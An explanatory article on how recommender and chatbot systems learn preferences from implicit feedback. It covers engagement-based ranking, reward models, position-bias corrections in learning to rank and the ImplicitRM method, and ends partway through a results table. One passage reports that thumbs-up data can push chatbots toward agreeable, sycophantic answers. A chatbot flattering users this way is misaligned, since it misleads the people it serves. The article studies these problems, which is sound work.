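# Learning Preferences from User Behaviour When Objections Are Recorded as Interest

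## How user behaviour becomes a training label

Learning preferences from user behaviour means training a software system on records of what people did while using it, such as which results they clicked, how long they read and which posts they answered. Search engines and social media feeds depend on these records, and companies that run chatbots have begun to train them on users' reactions too. The records are plentiful and inexpensive to collect, whereas most people never rate anything. But people also react to things they dislike. Someone who objects to a post may open it, read to the end and reply, and each of those actions can look the same in the data as an admirer's. A system trained on that data may supply more of what the person objected to.

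A journalist described a case of this in the August 2026 essay *Don’t Feed It*. On Threads, Meta's social network, the journalist replied to object to a post attacking transgender players in the WNBA, the American women's basketball league. For days afterwards, the feed showed almost nothing but hostile posts about trans people, most of them from strangers. One person's account cannot establish what the ranking software did with the reply. The journalist mentions that Fox News had been covering the subject for weeks, so more of these posts may have been circulating anyway. Still, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern among users of X, formerly Twitter, in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed the mechanism there, writing that "angry replies were causing people to see more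 of that content" in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier added that a change in July 2026 had greatly reduced the effect.

### Implicit and explicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a thumbs-down or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system records during ordinary use and its designers take as a sign of preference, such as a click, a purchase, a reply or dwell time (how long someone stays on a page, post or video). Explicit feedback is clearer, but Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), reviewing earlier work in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, note that few users actively give it and that more expressive users are over-represented.

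Writers disagree about which signals are explicit feedback and which are implicit. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) classes a "like" as explicit, while Li and colleagues class it as implicit. Engineers at X list likes and replies as explicit signals, and clicks and profile visits as implicit ones. The most useful test is probably whether the user meant to judge the item by using the button or form. By that test, a like is explicit, but a reply is implicit however much effort it takes, because the user is addressing another person and the system only records it.

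Even this test leaves some cases unclear. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of Chinese social platforms and found that some skipped videos quickly, or clicked posts deliberately, to steer the feed, a practice they call intentional implicit feedback. Such users know that the platform tracks their behaviour, but this knowledge does not always change what people do. The journalist on Threads, for example, replied despite knowing the risk.

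Engagement is any recorded reaction to an item, and valence is whether that reaction expresses approval, disapproval or neither. A count of replies measures engagement but not valence.

### From a reply to a ranking

*Streaming logging pipeline of home timeline prediction system* (2020) describes how Twitter turned user actions into training data. When the server placed a tweet in someone's timeline, the system logged the tweet's features, the facts about it that the ranking model would use. It then waited for a set period, the join window, to see whether the user engaged. If an engagement arrived in time, the system attached it to the features as a label and the tweet became a positive example. Otherwise the tweet became a negative example. The pipeline discarded part of the data to keep the volume manageable, sorted the rest into separate datasets for favourites, replies and other engagements,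 and passed these to the programs that trained the model. The redesigned pipeline cut the time needed to refresh the model from seven days to about one.

Suppose a user replies angrily to a tweet. The tweet becomes a positive example in the reply dataset. This label is accurate, because the user did reply. A model trained on many such labels may predict very well which tweets this user will answer.

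The trouble starts when the system turns predicted replies into a ranking. In the notes to the code it released in May 2026, X (2026) describes a model that estimates the probability of fifteen different actions for each post, among them liking, replying, sharing, blocking the author and reporting the post. A second component adds these up:

final score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, so the system can count disapproval against a post. But it predicts only one probability for a reply, whether friendly or hostile. If that probability has a positive weight, a post the user will probably argue with ranks higher, just as one they will probably answer warmly does. A high predicted chance of a block could lower the first post again, but the system has little basis for predicting a block from a user who argues and never blocks anyone.

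The reply can also affect the feed before anyone retrains the model. X's model takes the user's recent likes, replies and shares as input each time it ranks posts, so a new reply can alter the next ranking. That would fit the speed of the change on Threads, although Meta's system may work differently.

### What a reward model does

Chatbot developers also need to turn human judgement into a number, and for this they use a reward model, which predicts how good an output is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual procedure in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train the reward model on them, and finally use the reward model's scores to train the language model further. Each item of preference data is typically a prompt x with two answers, one that a person preferred (y⁺) and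 one they rejected (y⁻). The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between the scores into the probability that a person would prefer y⁺: P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the preferred answers tend to score higher.

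The third step is to use those scores to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes responses to a prompt, the reward model rates them, and the training algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop, with several reward signals whose relative weights shape the result. Lambert adds that this is now one part of a longer training process, and that it mostly affects style and preferences that are hard to specify. The reward model stands in for people throughout this step and rates more responses than any panel of raters could. Any mistake it has learned about what people approve of therefore becomes part of what the chatbot is trained to do.

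Preferences can come from a deployment log, the stored record of how users interacted with a released system, instead of from paid raters. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model this way at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot could press and hold a message to attach a heart, and about 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers labelled a response 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it had none. They assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to estimate the probability of a heart from the response and the conversation before it. They used that estimate as one of three rewards for the chatbot, alongside helpfulness and safety.

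Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because its sentiment is easy to interpret, and a 1 in their data is fairly safe to read as approval. Their method defines 0 as negative feedback, but in the dataset a 0 means only that nobody left a heart. A delighted user who never touches the button therefore gets the same label as one who typed a furious complaint.

### Four questions about one log entry

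To infer what a user wants from a log entry, a designer has to determine whether the user saw the item, whether they reacted to it, whether the reaction was approving, and whether their judgement was sound. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

It is uncertain whether the user saw the item, because the server records what it sent but not what the user looked at. The technical term for looking at an item is examination. People examine items near the top of a page more often than those below, whatever their quality, a tendency known as position bias. If the user did not click an item, they may have rejected it or never seen it.

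Many people who look at an item and form an opinion leave no record of it. Propensity is the probability that such a person leaves a record or, in work on examination, that a person looks at the item at all. It varies a good deal with the setting. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that chatbot users often copy a satisfying factual answer but rarely copy a line of casual conversation, even when they enjoyed it. Treating a missing record as rejection would penalise casual conversation for reasons unrelated to its quality.

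Even when a user reacts, it may be unclear whether the reaction is positive or negative. In 2024, X's owner, Elon Musk, acknowledged that the platform's algorithm took forwarding a post as a strong sign of liking it and could not detect when the reason was outrage, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk reveals how X algorithm works*. Follow-up messages to a chatbot are similarly ambiguous. A message may correct a bad answer, but it may also just advance the task, as *UPSHIFT* (2026) acknowledges in its method for learning from such messages.

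Finally, a user may sincerely approve of something that is wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards a confident but false answer. OpenAI reported in 2025 that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can favour agreeable responses. Better detection of anger would not help here, because the approval is real. The journalist's reply poses the opposite problem, because the objection was clear but the system apparently recorded it as interest.

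### The assumption that behaviour holds no objections

Designers' standard assumption has long been that valence is positive. Hu, Koren and Volinsky gave the classic statement of this assumption in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, a 2008 paper about recommending television shows. They listed "No negative feedback" first among the characteristics of implicit data. They argued that what people watch suggests what they like, while a show someone did not watch might be one they dislike or one they have never heard of. Most of the dislike in a dataset should therefore lie among the items with no recorded action.

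"Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets" separates preference from confidence. Let r be the number of times a user watched a show in full, counting a 70% viewing as 0.7. The preference p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence is c = 1 + αr, and α = 40 worked well in the paper's experiments. A show the user never watched gets p = 0 with a confidence of 1, and a show watched twice gets p = 1 with a confidence of 81. The model is then trained to find numerical profiles of users and shows that reproduce the values of p, and errors count more where c is large.

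Hu and colleagues knew that this was an approximation. They mention buyers who were disappointed with a product, gifts bought for somebody else, and viewers who have fallen asleep in front of the television. The confidence term is meant to reduce the noise from such cases, because an action somebody keeps repeating is more likely to reflect their opinion. That seems right for television, where viewers have no way to object through the set and few people sit through a programme they hate week after week.

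Replies break the assumption, since replying is one of the main ways to object. If r counted replies, a user who wrote three angry ones would receive p = 1 with a confidence of 121. Each additional angry reply would raise the confidence in a preference that the user had denied.

The idea has lasted well beyond television, and Li and colleagues note that researchers still typically consider implicit feedback positive. Wang and colleagues, who treat missing feedback far more carefully, write the recorded feedback as Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user approves and T is 1 if the user acts on it. Disapproval is therefore always recorded as 0. That is plausible for copying an answer, their main example, but false for replying to a post, since users also reply when they disapprove.

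### A post with 1,000 viewers

To illustrate the size of the error, suppose 1,000 people look at a post. Of these, 300 approve of it, 100 object to it and 600 are indifferent. Ten per cent of the approvers press "like" and 2% reply. None of the objectors press "like", but 12% reply. The indifferent people do neither.

| Viewers | Number | Likes | Replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approve | 300 | 30 | 6 |
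| Object | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Indifferent | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Total in the log | 1,000 | 30 | 18 |

The log holds only the bottom row, 30 likes and 18 replies. Approvers outnumber objectors by three to one, yet objectors wrote 12 of the 18 replies because they are six times as likely to reply. A system that counts every reply as a sign of interest therefore mislabels two thirds of them.

A second post also reaches 1,000 people, of whom 400 approve, 600 are indifferent and none object. At the same rates, it gets 40 likes and 8 replies. Both posts get 48 reactions, so a system that weights likes and replies equally would rank them equally. If a reply counts twice as much as a like, the first post, which 100 people objected to, ranks higher, with a score of 66 to the second post's 56.

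## Correcting click records for what users saw

The example of the two posts assumed that 1,000 people had looked at each one. A real log rarely includes that number, because it does not record which posts users examined. Search engine researchers have developed methods for this problem, called unbiased learning to rank, which train a ranking system on clicks while correcting for position and similar biases. The same reasoning has since appeared in work on chatbots. Wang and colleagues' formula, in which a record requires both approval and action, has the same structure as the click model described here.

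### The position-based model

Most of this work assumes that a user clicks an item only after examining it and finding it attractive. The position-based model, which Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, call foundational to the field, turns this into a product:

P(click on item d at rank k) = θₖ × γ_d

Here θₖ is the probability that a user examines rank k, and γ_d is the probability that a user who examines item d finds it attractive as an answer to their query. Examination depends only on the rank, and attractiveness depends only on the item and the query.

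Both halves of that assumption are simplifications. Eye-tracking studies support position bias in general, but some people scroll further than others. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) points out that users differ in what they search for and how they examine results, so using a single examination probability per rank for all users can mislead. Attractiveness is also different from approval. An infuriating headline may have a high γ, and none of the corrections below would lower it.

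### Inverse propensity scoring

Suppose item A is always at rank 1, which every user examines, and 30% of users click it. Item B is always at rank 5, which only 20% of users examine, and 10% of users click it. On raw clicks, A looks three times as good. But out of every 1,000 users whose page includes B, only 200 look at it, and 100 of those 200 click. Dividing each click rate by the examination probability gives the attractiveness of each item:

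| Item | Rank | Click rate | Examination probability | Corrected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| B | 5 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

Dividing a result's clicks by the probability that users examined it, called the propensity, can reverse the order suggested by raw clicks. This technique, inverse propensity scoring, goes back to survey sampling in the 1950s. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) made it into a general method for training rankers on clicks.

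The proof that it works is short. For one user and one item, let r be 1 if the user would find the item attractive and 0 otherwise. Let o be 1 if the user examines the item, which happens with probability p. A click needs both, so c = o × r. Averaging over the chance of examination gives:

E[c / p] = E[o] × r / p = p × r / p = r

On average, then, the corrected click equals the user's true opinion. The proof requires p to be above zero, since no weight can recover opinions about an item that nobody sees. The correction must also use the right value of p. If a designer believes 10% of users examine rank 5 when 20% do, every item there will look twice as attractive as it is.

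The same argument covers whole rankings, because a sum of unbiased estimates is unbiased. Joachims and colleagues score a ranking by adding up the positions of its relevant results, so a lower total is better. To estimate the total for a new ranking from old clicks, they divide each clicked result's position in the new ranking by its propensity in the old one, then sum these values. Results without a click add nothing, so the designer doesn't have to decide whether a missing click means the user rejected the result or didn't look at it.

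Real users also click results they turn out not to want. Joachims and colleagues show that the method still works if users who examine a result are more likely to click it when it is relevant, by the same margin at every rank. The unwanted clicks make the estimates inexact, but with enough data the best ranking still gets the best score.

The first test of this correction was a simulation in which about a third of clicks fell on irrelevant results. A ranker trained on corrected clicks kept improving as the data grew, and approached the quality of one trained on a full set of expert labels. The ranker trained on raw clicks hardly improved, because extra data reduces random error but not the bias.

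The researchers then ran a live test on a search engine for scientific articles. They trained two rankers on 21 days of clicks, one with the correction and one without, and mixed their results on the same page to see which ranker's results users clicked more. The corrected ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. It also beat the site's hand-tuned ranker by 87 to 48, with 83 ties. Both wins are clear, but they come from a few hundred queries on one specialist site, and success was itself measured in clicks.

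### Where the propensities come from

These corrections depend on knowing how often users examine each rank. The most direct way to measure this is to move results at random. If 30% of users click an item at rank 1, and only 6% click it after a random swap to rank 5, then users examine rank 5 about a fifth as often as rank 1. The ratio is enough, because multiplying every propensity by the same constant does not change the order of the corrected values. Swaps make the results worse for some users, so Joachims and colleagues exchanged only the top result with a randomly chosen one from the first 21. They needed just seven days of such data.

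Companies can sometimes avoid deliberate swaps by using differences between rankers. Many run A/B tests, experiments that randomly assign users to versions of a system and compare the results. If two versions place the same result at different ranks for the same query, its two click rates give the same kind of ratio as a swap. The comparison is fair only if the rank differs for reasons unrelated to how much those users would like the result.

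A third approach estimates examination and attractiveness together from ordinary clicks. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (Ai, Bi and colleagues, 2018) presents the dual learning algorithm, which trains a ranker on clicks corrected with the current propensity estimates, and estimates the propensities from clicks corrected with the ranker's current scores. This requires no experiment, but it is circular. Accurate estimates of relevance require accurate propensities and vice versa, as *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) points out.

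One way to separate position bias from relevance is to judge relevance without using the clicks. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) uses a language model to score each item's relevance, then compares click rates at different ranks among items with the same score. This works if the score captures what attracts users. If lower-ranked items are less appealing in ways the score misses, the estimate of position bias will wrongly include that difference.

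In Joachims and colleagues' simulations, overestimating small propensities did little harm and still worked better than ignoring the bias. Underestimating them could do real damage, because it inflates the weight of clicks that already carry a lot of weight.

### Variance and doubly robust estimation

A click at rank 5 in the example counts as five clicks. At a rank that 1% of users examine, it would count as a hundred, and a few accidental clicks could decide the ranking. With 1,000 showings of each item, the standard error is about 0.015 for A and 0.047 for B, so B needs roughly eleven times as many showings for the same precision. With 100 showings, B's estimate would be 0.50 with a standard error of 0.15, too imprecise to place B reliably above A. Joachims and colleagues found that on small datasets the uncorrected ranker did better than the corrected one.

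The usual remedy is clipping, which sets a floor under the propensities. Clipping reduces variance but brings back some of the bias. For illustration, an unrealistically high floor of 0.4 would change B's corrected value to 0.10 / 0.4 = 0.25, putting A ahead of B again.

Doubly robust estimation reduces the problem by starting from a prediction. A model guesses each item's attractiveness, and the clicks serve only to correct the guess. The standard version of this technique needs a record of who received the treatment, which here means who examined the item, and click logs have no such record. Oosterhuis (2023), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, solved this by using the expected rate of examination at each rank. Simplified to one item at one rank, the estimate is:

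estimate = m + (click rate − θ × m) / w

Here m is the model's prediction, θ is the examination probability, and w is the propensity after any clipping. Suppose the model predicts 0.45 for item B. This implies a click rate of 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, but the actual rate is 0.10. Dividing the difference of 0.01 by the clipped propensity of 0.4 gives a correction of 0.025. Adding this to the prediction gives an estimate of 0.475, which puts B ahead again despite the clipping.

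The name refers to the two ways the estimate can be right. If the guess is correct, the second term averages to zero whatever w is. If w is the true propensity, m cancels out and the formula reduces to inverse propensity scoring. In both cases, the designer needs the right θ to know how many clicks to expect.

In every simulation of top-5 rankings that Oosterhuis ran, the doubly robust method needed fewer than a million logged interactions to match what inverse propensity scoring achieved with a billion. In later simulations, reported in *Document Similarity Enhanced IPS Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025), the advantage was less consistent. For top-10 rankings with 10,000 clicks, the doubly robust method raised the ranking score from 0.473 to 0.505, while inverse propensity scoring left it unchanged. With 100 million clicks, the doubly robust method scored 0.540 against 0.522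 for inverse propensity scoring on top-10 rankings, but 0.552 against 0.560 on top-30 rankings.

### Trust bias

Rank can influence users even after they have looked at a result. Trust bias is the tendency to click high-ranked items because one trusts the ranking, even when the items themselves are not what one wants. The standard model, from Agarwal and colleagues in 2019, gives each rank two click probabilities for users who have examined the item: ε⁺ₖ if it is relevant to them and ε⁻ₖ if it is not. The overall probability of a click is then:

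P(click) = θₖ × [ε⁺ₖ × γ + ε⁻ₖ × (1 − γ)] = αₖ × γ + βₖ

where αₖ = θₖ(ε⁺ₖ − ε⁻ₖ) and βₖ = θₖε⁻ₖ. The new part is βₖ, the clicks that an item gets at rank k even if nobody wants it. Dividing by a propensity cannot remove an amount that somebody needs to subtract. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, therefore proposed an affine correction, which subtracts βₖ from the click and then divides by αₖ. They proved that it gives an unbiased estimate when both bias parameters are right.

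Suppose all users look at the item at rank 1 and 20% of them want it. Those 20% click, and so do a quarter of the others because the item is at the top, so the click rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40. Another item, at rank 5, appeals to 30% of users, but only 20% of users look that far, and they click only if they want it, so its click rate is 0.06. Inverse propensity scoring estimates the items' appeal as 0.40 and 0.30, which puts them in the wrong order. The affine correction subtracts 0.25 from the first item's click rate and divides by 0.75, which gives the correct value of 0.20, and the second item's estimate stays at 0.30.

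The drawback is that each rank now has two unknown numbers. Moving an item changes both whether users see it and how they judge it, so a single swap no longer isolates examination. *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) shows that the affine correction remains biased when its parameters are inaccurate.

### When clicks cannot separate examination from attractiveness

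A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. In the first example, A appeared only at rank 1 and B only at rank 5, so we cannot tell from clicks which item is better without outside knowledge of the examination rates. If users examine rank 5 only 20% of the time, B's attractiveness is 0.50 and B is better than A. If they examine it 50% of the time, B's attractiveness is 0.20 and A is better. Both cases give B a click rate of exactly 10%, so more clicks would not help us choose between them.

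Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiability Matters*, worked out when this happens. They use a graph with a point for each rank and a line between two ranks if the same item, as described by its features, has appeared at both. Relevance is identifiable, up to a common scale, if and only if the lines connect all the points into a single group. An item shared by two ranks fixes the ratio between their examination rates, so a chain of shared items fixes the ratios among all the ranks it links. If the ranks fall into separate groups, the examination rates in one group can be scaled up or down relative to the others, and relevance adjusted to compensate, without changing any predicted click.

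Their simulations show that a designer could easily miss the problem. With ranks in two separate groups, the dual learning algorithm predicted click rates almost perfectly, yet its relevance scores had an average correlation of only 0.71 with the true ones. Moving one well-chosen item between the groups raised the correlation to 1.00. If designers can't run such an experiment, they can assume that two similar ranks have equal examination rates, which gave a correlation of 0.975.

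Position alone rarely causes trouble in large datasets, since results often change position. The risk grows when designers also model other influences on whether users examine a result, such as its type or context. Chen and colleagues combined position and result type into 20,704 conditions in TianGong-ST, a real search dataset, and found 2,900 disconnected groups. Modelling what users see in more detail can therefore make their preferences harder to learn.

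The most common way to apply these ideas in industry is the two-tower model. One neural network scores the item's content, and another scores the circumstances in which it was shown, such as its rank and the type of device. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a click probability. After training, engineers keep only the content network. Several studies have found that these models do worse when the clicks come from a better production ranker, which is worrying because every company tries to improve its ranker.

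Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, separated two explanations for this. One is identifiability, since a ranker that always returns the same order never moves an item between ranks. But they proved that the same item doesn't have to move if similar items appear at different ranks and the content score changes smoothly with the items' features. In simulations that met these conditions, two-tower models recovered the true position bias even from a ranker that never varied its order.

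The other explanation is that the production ranker confounds the data by putting good items where people look. Hager and colleagues found that this does no harm if the two-tower model can represent users' behaviour correctly. If it cannot, and its errors are related to where the ranker puts items, the ranker makes the bias worse. This happened, for instance, when the simulated ranker used all 136 features of each item and the two-tower model received only 100. Weighting the data to imitate an even spread of items over ranks removed the extra bias, but only where the ranker had varied its order at least a little.

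In practice these two conditions conflict. Extra features help the model represent users correctly but make it less likely that similar items appear at different ranks. Even where the data are adequate in principle, most methods report a single value for each quantity without indicating how uncertain it is. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis instead estimate a range of plausible values. In their simulations, the ranges centred on the true examination rates, while the conventional model underestimated the rates for the top three ranks.

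### Results on Baidu's search data

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations in which the researchers wrote the rules for how users click. The largest public test on real behaviour uses a dataset from the Chinese search engine Baidu that Zou and colleagues released in 2022. The dataset contains over 1.2 billion search sessions, plus 397,572 pairs of queries and documents that experts rated for relevance. Zou and colleagues tried four correction methods on it, and overall none did significantly better than training on raw clicks.

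Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected that the original experiments were at fault, because a random ordering of the documents scored better than all of the original models, and Zou and colleagues had used ready-made propensities instead of estimating them from Baidu's data. Hager's team cleaned the data, estimated position bias in four ways, and retrained everything on about 1.8 million sessions. The table gives their results with features from their own language model. The measure, DCG@10, adds up the expert ratings of the top ten results, giving more weight to those near the top.

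| Way of training the ranker | Raw clicks | With correction |
|---|---:|---|
| Pointwise (each result separately) | 7.546 | 7.436 inverse propensity scoring; 7.639 two-tower; 7.657 RegressionEM, a joint-estimation method |
| Listwise (all results on a page together) | 7.844 | 7.885 inverse propensity scoring; 7.890 dual learning |
| LambdaRank (pairs of results, weighted by their effect on the ranking) | 8.233 | 8.216 pairwise debiasing |

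Random order scored 6.693. The largest gain from any correction was 0.11 points, while switching from pointwise training to LambdaRank on raw clicks gained 0.69. BM25, a decades-old formula that counts matching words without using clicks, beat every model in the table, scoring 9.544.

Corrections had larger but inconsistent effects when the researchers used them to train the language model itself. The two-tower method raised the pointwise score from 7.251 to 7.456. Inverse propensity scoring lowered the listwise score from 8.478 to 7.450, and dual learning lowered it to 7.802.

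Newer results are broadly similar. *RewardRank* (2025) trains on whether a page of results received any click. It scored 8.42, above the baselines in its comparison but below the 8.478 of the language model that Hager and colleagues had trained on raw clicks. In *CLAX*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) were the first to train click models on the entire Baidu dataset. When they tested ranking on a smaller part of it, models that predicted clicks better still did not reliably rank better, although some more complex models of browsing ranked about as well as the earlier listwise methods.

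The most optimistic recent report is on the control function, a technique from econometrics. It models how the old ranker placed the items and adds the part of the placement that this model doesn't explain to the click model, so it needs neither propensities nor random swaps. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias* (2025) tested it on a Baidu subset and other data, and *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) reports that it outperforms existing corrections on benchmark and industrial datasets. The method also removes the effect of position from the clicks used to choose between models, since raw clicks can favour the wrong one.

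A lack of position bias does not explain why corrections with sound proofs improved Baidu's rankings so little. In all four estimates, users strongly favoured the top ranks, and the pointwise corrections predicted clicks better than the uncorrected model. Hager and colleagues also doubt that identifiability was the problem, because quite different methods produced similar examination rates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, since they believe Baidu's system moved results between ranks in response to context rather than by chance.

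A mismatch between training and testing probably played some part. Only 12.7% of the queries that experts rated occur in the training data. The models also learned from results that Baidu had placed in its top ten, while the test included documents from much further down the list. Experts may also disagree with users about what is relevant. A person in the middle of a search may click something that a rater, who sees only the query, would rate poorly. The corrections could then be recovering what users find attractive while the test measures something else. To check this, researchers would need clicks and expert ratings for the same queries, and the Baidu data contain very few such queries.

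## Why correcting for exposure does not separate approval from disapproval

The corrections in the last section estimate how often users would react to an item if all of them looked at it, but not why they would react. Users may reply because they are angry, so these corrections leave most of the problem unsolved for replies.

### Adding valence to the click model

In the position-based model, a single number, γ, covers everything that happens after a user examines an item. To bring in valence, we can split the users who examine the item into three groups. Let A be the share who approve of it, O the share who object and N the share who are indifferent, so that A + O + N = 1. Let a, o and n be the probabilities that someone in each group reacts in a particular way, for example by replying. The reaction rate at rank k is then:

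P(reaction) = θₖ × (A × a + O × o + N × n)

Inverse propensity scoring divides this by θₖ, which removes the examination probability but leaves the sum in brackets unchanged. The result is an unbiased estimate of the share of viewers who would send any reply, friendly or hostile.

Take the post with 1,000 viewers, of whom 18 replied. Its corrected reply rate is 1.8% wherever it appears on the page. Because 2% of approvers reply, 12% of objectors do and the indifferent never do, this gives one equation:

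0.02 × A + 0.12 × O = 0.018

Many mixtures of viewers satisfy it:

| Approve | Object | Indifferent | Corrected reply rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 60% | 5% | 35% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 1.8% |
| 0% | 15% | 85% | 1.8% |

A post that 90% of viewers approve of and none object to gets the same reply rate, 1.8%, as a post that none approve of and 15% object to. More data would measure that rate more precisely but would not show which combination of approval and objection produced it. A designer therefore cannot work out from replies what share of viewers approve or object, even knowing how often each group replies.

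The other tools from search do not help either. Moving the post to another rank changes θₖ but not the mixture of viewers. When the data meet the condition that Chen and colleagues proved, the designer can recover relevance up to a common scale, but for replies this means recovering the whole bracket. The affine correction for trust bias subtracts reactions that do not reflect what users want, but it subtracts the same amount from every item at a given rank, whereas the number of hostile replies depends on the item.

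### What a second signal can add

The like rate gives a second equation. In the example, 10% of approvers press "like" and nobody else does, so a like rate of 3.0% means that 0.10 × A = 0.030 and A = 30%. Those approvers account for 0.6 points of the 1.8% reply rate. Objectors account for the other 1.2 points, so O = 0.012 / 0.12 = 10%. The remaining 60% of viewers are indifferent. A designer who knows the reaction rates can therefore recover all three shares from the two totals in the log.

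This works because approvers and objectors use likes and replies in different proportions. Suppose the second signal were sharing instead, and 1% of approvers and 6% of objectors shared the post. Objectors would be six times as likely as approvers to share, just as they are to reply. The share rate would then be half the reply rate for every mixture in the table, so it would add no information. When the indifferent do not react, two signals separate the groups only if a₁ × o₂ differs from a₂ × o₁, where the subscripts number the signals. If the two products are close, a small random error in either rate causes a large error in the result. Even with likes and replies, the estimate of 10% objectors has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, because there are only 18 replies.

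More viewers would reduce that error, but they would not correct a wrong reaction rate. If objectors in fact reply at 6%, the same 12 hostile replies imply 200 objectors, or 20% of viewers. The log is identical in both cases. Without a reply rate for objectors, their share of viewers could be anything from 1.2%, if there were 12 and all of them replied, to 70%, if there were 700 and most did not reply.

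The log cannot supply the missing rates either. There are six reaction rates, one for each combination of signal (like or reply) and group (approvers, objectors or the indifferent). Each post adds two measurements, its like rate and its reply rate, but also two unknowns, its shares of approvers and objectors. The unknowns therefore outnumber the measurements by six, however many posts the log holds. The example sets three of the reaction rates to zero by assuming that the indifferent never react and that objectors never press "like". The other three have to come from outside the log.

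A survey is the most direct way to estimate how often approving and disapproving viewers each reply. A platform can ask a random sample of viewers what they thought of a post, compare their answers with what they did, and apply the resulting rates to other posts. This assumes that people who answer the survey behave like those who don't, and that the rates hold across subjects. Reading the replies is easier, and would show that 12 of the 18 were hostile and shouldn't be counted as interest, but it would not show how many other viewers objected without replying.

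The alternative is to assume what one of the signals means. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) did this with data from millions of Twitter users. It treated a tweet's value to the user as a hidden variable and assumed that users do not value tweets on which they press "See less often". With that button as an anchor, the model estimated how strongly each other action indicates value. Retweets ranked first, followed by replies and then clicks. This ranking describes the average reply, so if a user replies to argue with a tweet and never presses the button, the model still counts the reply as moderately good evidence of value.

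### How ImplicitRM works

Chatbot logs raise the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues' method for training a reward model on them, ImplicitRM, starts from their formula Y = Y* × T, with copying as the recorded action. This puts every response into one of four groups:

| Group | Approves (Y*) | Acts (T) | Recorded copy (Y) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 |
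| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The log shows only the last column. Copied responses must belong to the first group, but an uncopied response could belong to any of the other three. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each of the three is. A language model, which they leave unchanged, converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers. From that list, one small neural network estimates p, the probability that the user approves, and another estimates t, the probability that the user acts. Apart from a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable, the probabilities for an uncopied response are:

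- Negative and active: (1 − p) × t / (1 − p × t)
- Positive and passive: p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)
- Negative and passive: (1 − p) × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

Suppose a user has a 60% chance of approving of a response (p = 0.6) and a 50% chance of seeing it (t = 0.5), and copies it whenever both happen. Users then copy the response 30% of the time. If a user did not copy it, there is about a 29% chance that they saw it and disapproved, a 43% chance that they would have approved but didn't see it, and a 29% chance that they didn't see it and would have disapproved. Training therefore counts the response as 43% approved and 57% disapproved, while a naive method would count it as fully disapproved.

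The training objective for the first network is an ordinary classification loss with these fractions as labels:

loss = −average of [w × log p + (1 − w) × log(1 − p)]

Here w is the probability that the user approves given what the log shows. It is 1 for a copied response and the positive-and-passive probability for an uncopied one. The second network's loss has the same form but replaces w with the probability that the user acted. Training alternates between computing the group probabilities from the current networks and adjusting both networks with those probabilities held fixed. Wang and colleagues derive the two losses from a lower bound on the likelihood of the log.

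They also prove that the first loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss a designer would compute if every user's real preference were on record. The main step is to show that averaging the probability of approval over both possible records, copied and uncopied, gives back the overall probability of approval. But the theorem requires the group probabilities to be correct, and calculating them correctly requires the true p, which the method is supposed to find. The theorem therefore establishes that the objective is right when the weights are right, but not that training will arrive at the right weights.

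### The simulated tests

Wang and colleagues had no log with known preferences, so they built artificial logs from three public datasets. HelpSteer has about 37,000 responses with helpfulness scores, UltraFeedback has responses to about 64,000 prompts with overall scores from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has over 30,000 dialogues rated for harmfulness. They split each dataset's scores at the median to create good and bad labels, then hid some of the good labels to imitate users who approve without copying. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's predictions account for.

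| Dataset | Uncopied treated as bad | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
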